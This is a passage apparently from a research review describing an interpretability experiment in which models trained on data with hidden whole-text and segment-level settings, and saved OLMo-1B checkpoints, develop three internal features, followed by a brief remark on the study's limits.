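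In their small experiment, every sequence had a hidden setting for the whole text and another for each segment, and the model needed both to predict certain tokens well. A comparison set kept the same surface statistics but removed the overall setting. Models trained on the data with both settings showed the three features significantly more strongly. The researchers then trained one larger model on text from an artificial grammar and another on text generated from short word sequences alone. The grammar-trained model developed all three features, but the other did not. Saved versions of OLMo-1B, a model trained on natural language, also developed all three.

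Rohweder and colleagues connect controlled data, training over time and a broadly trained model in one study. But their data has no annotated solutions, and the features they track are too general to show whether a model can carry a 1 or apply De Morgan's law.
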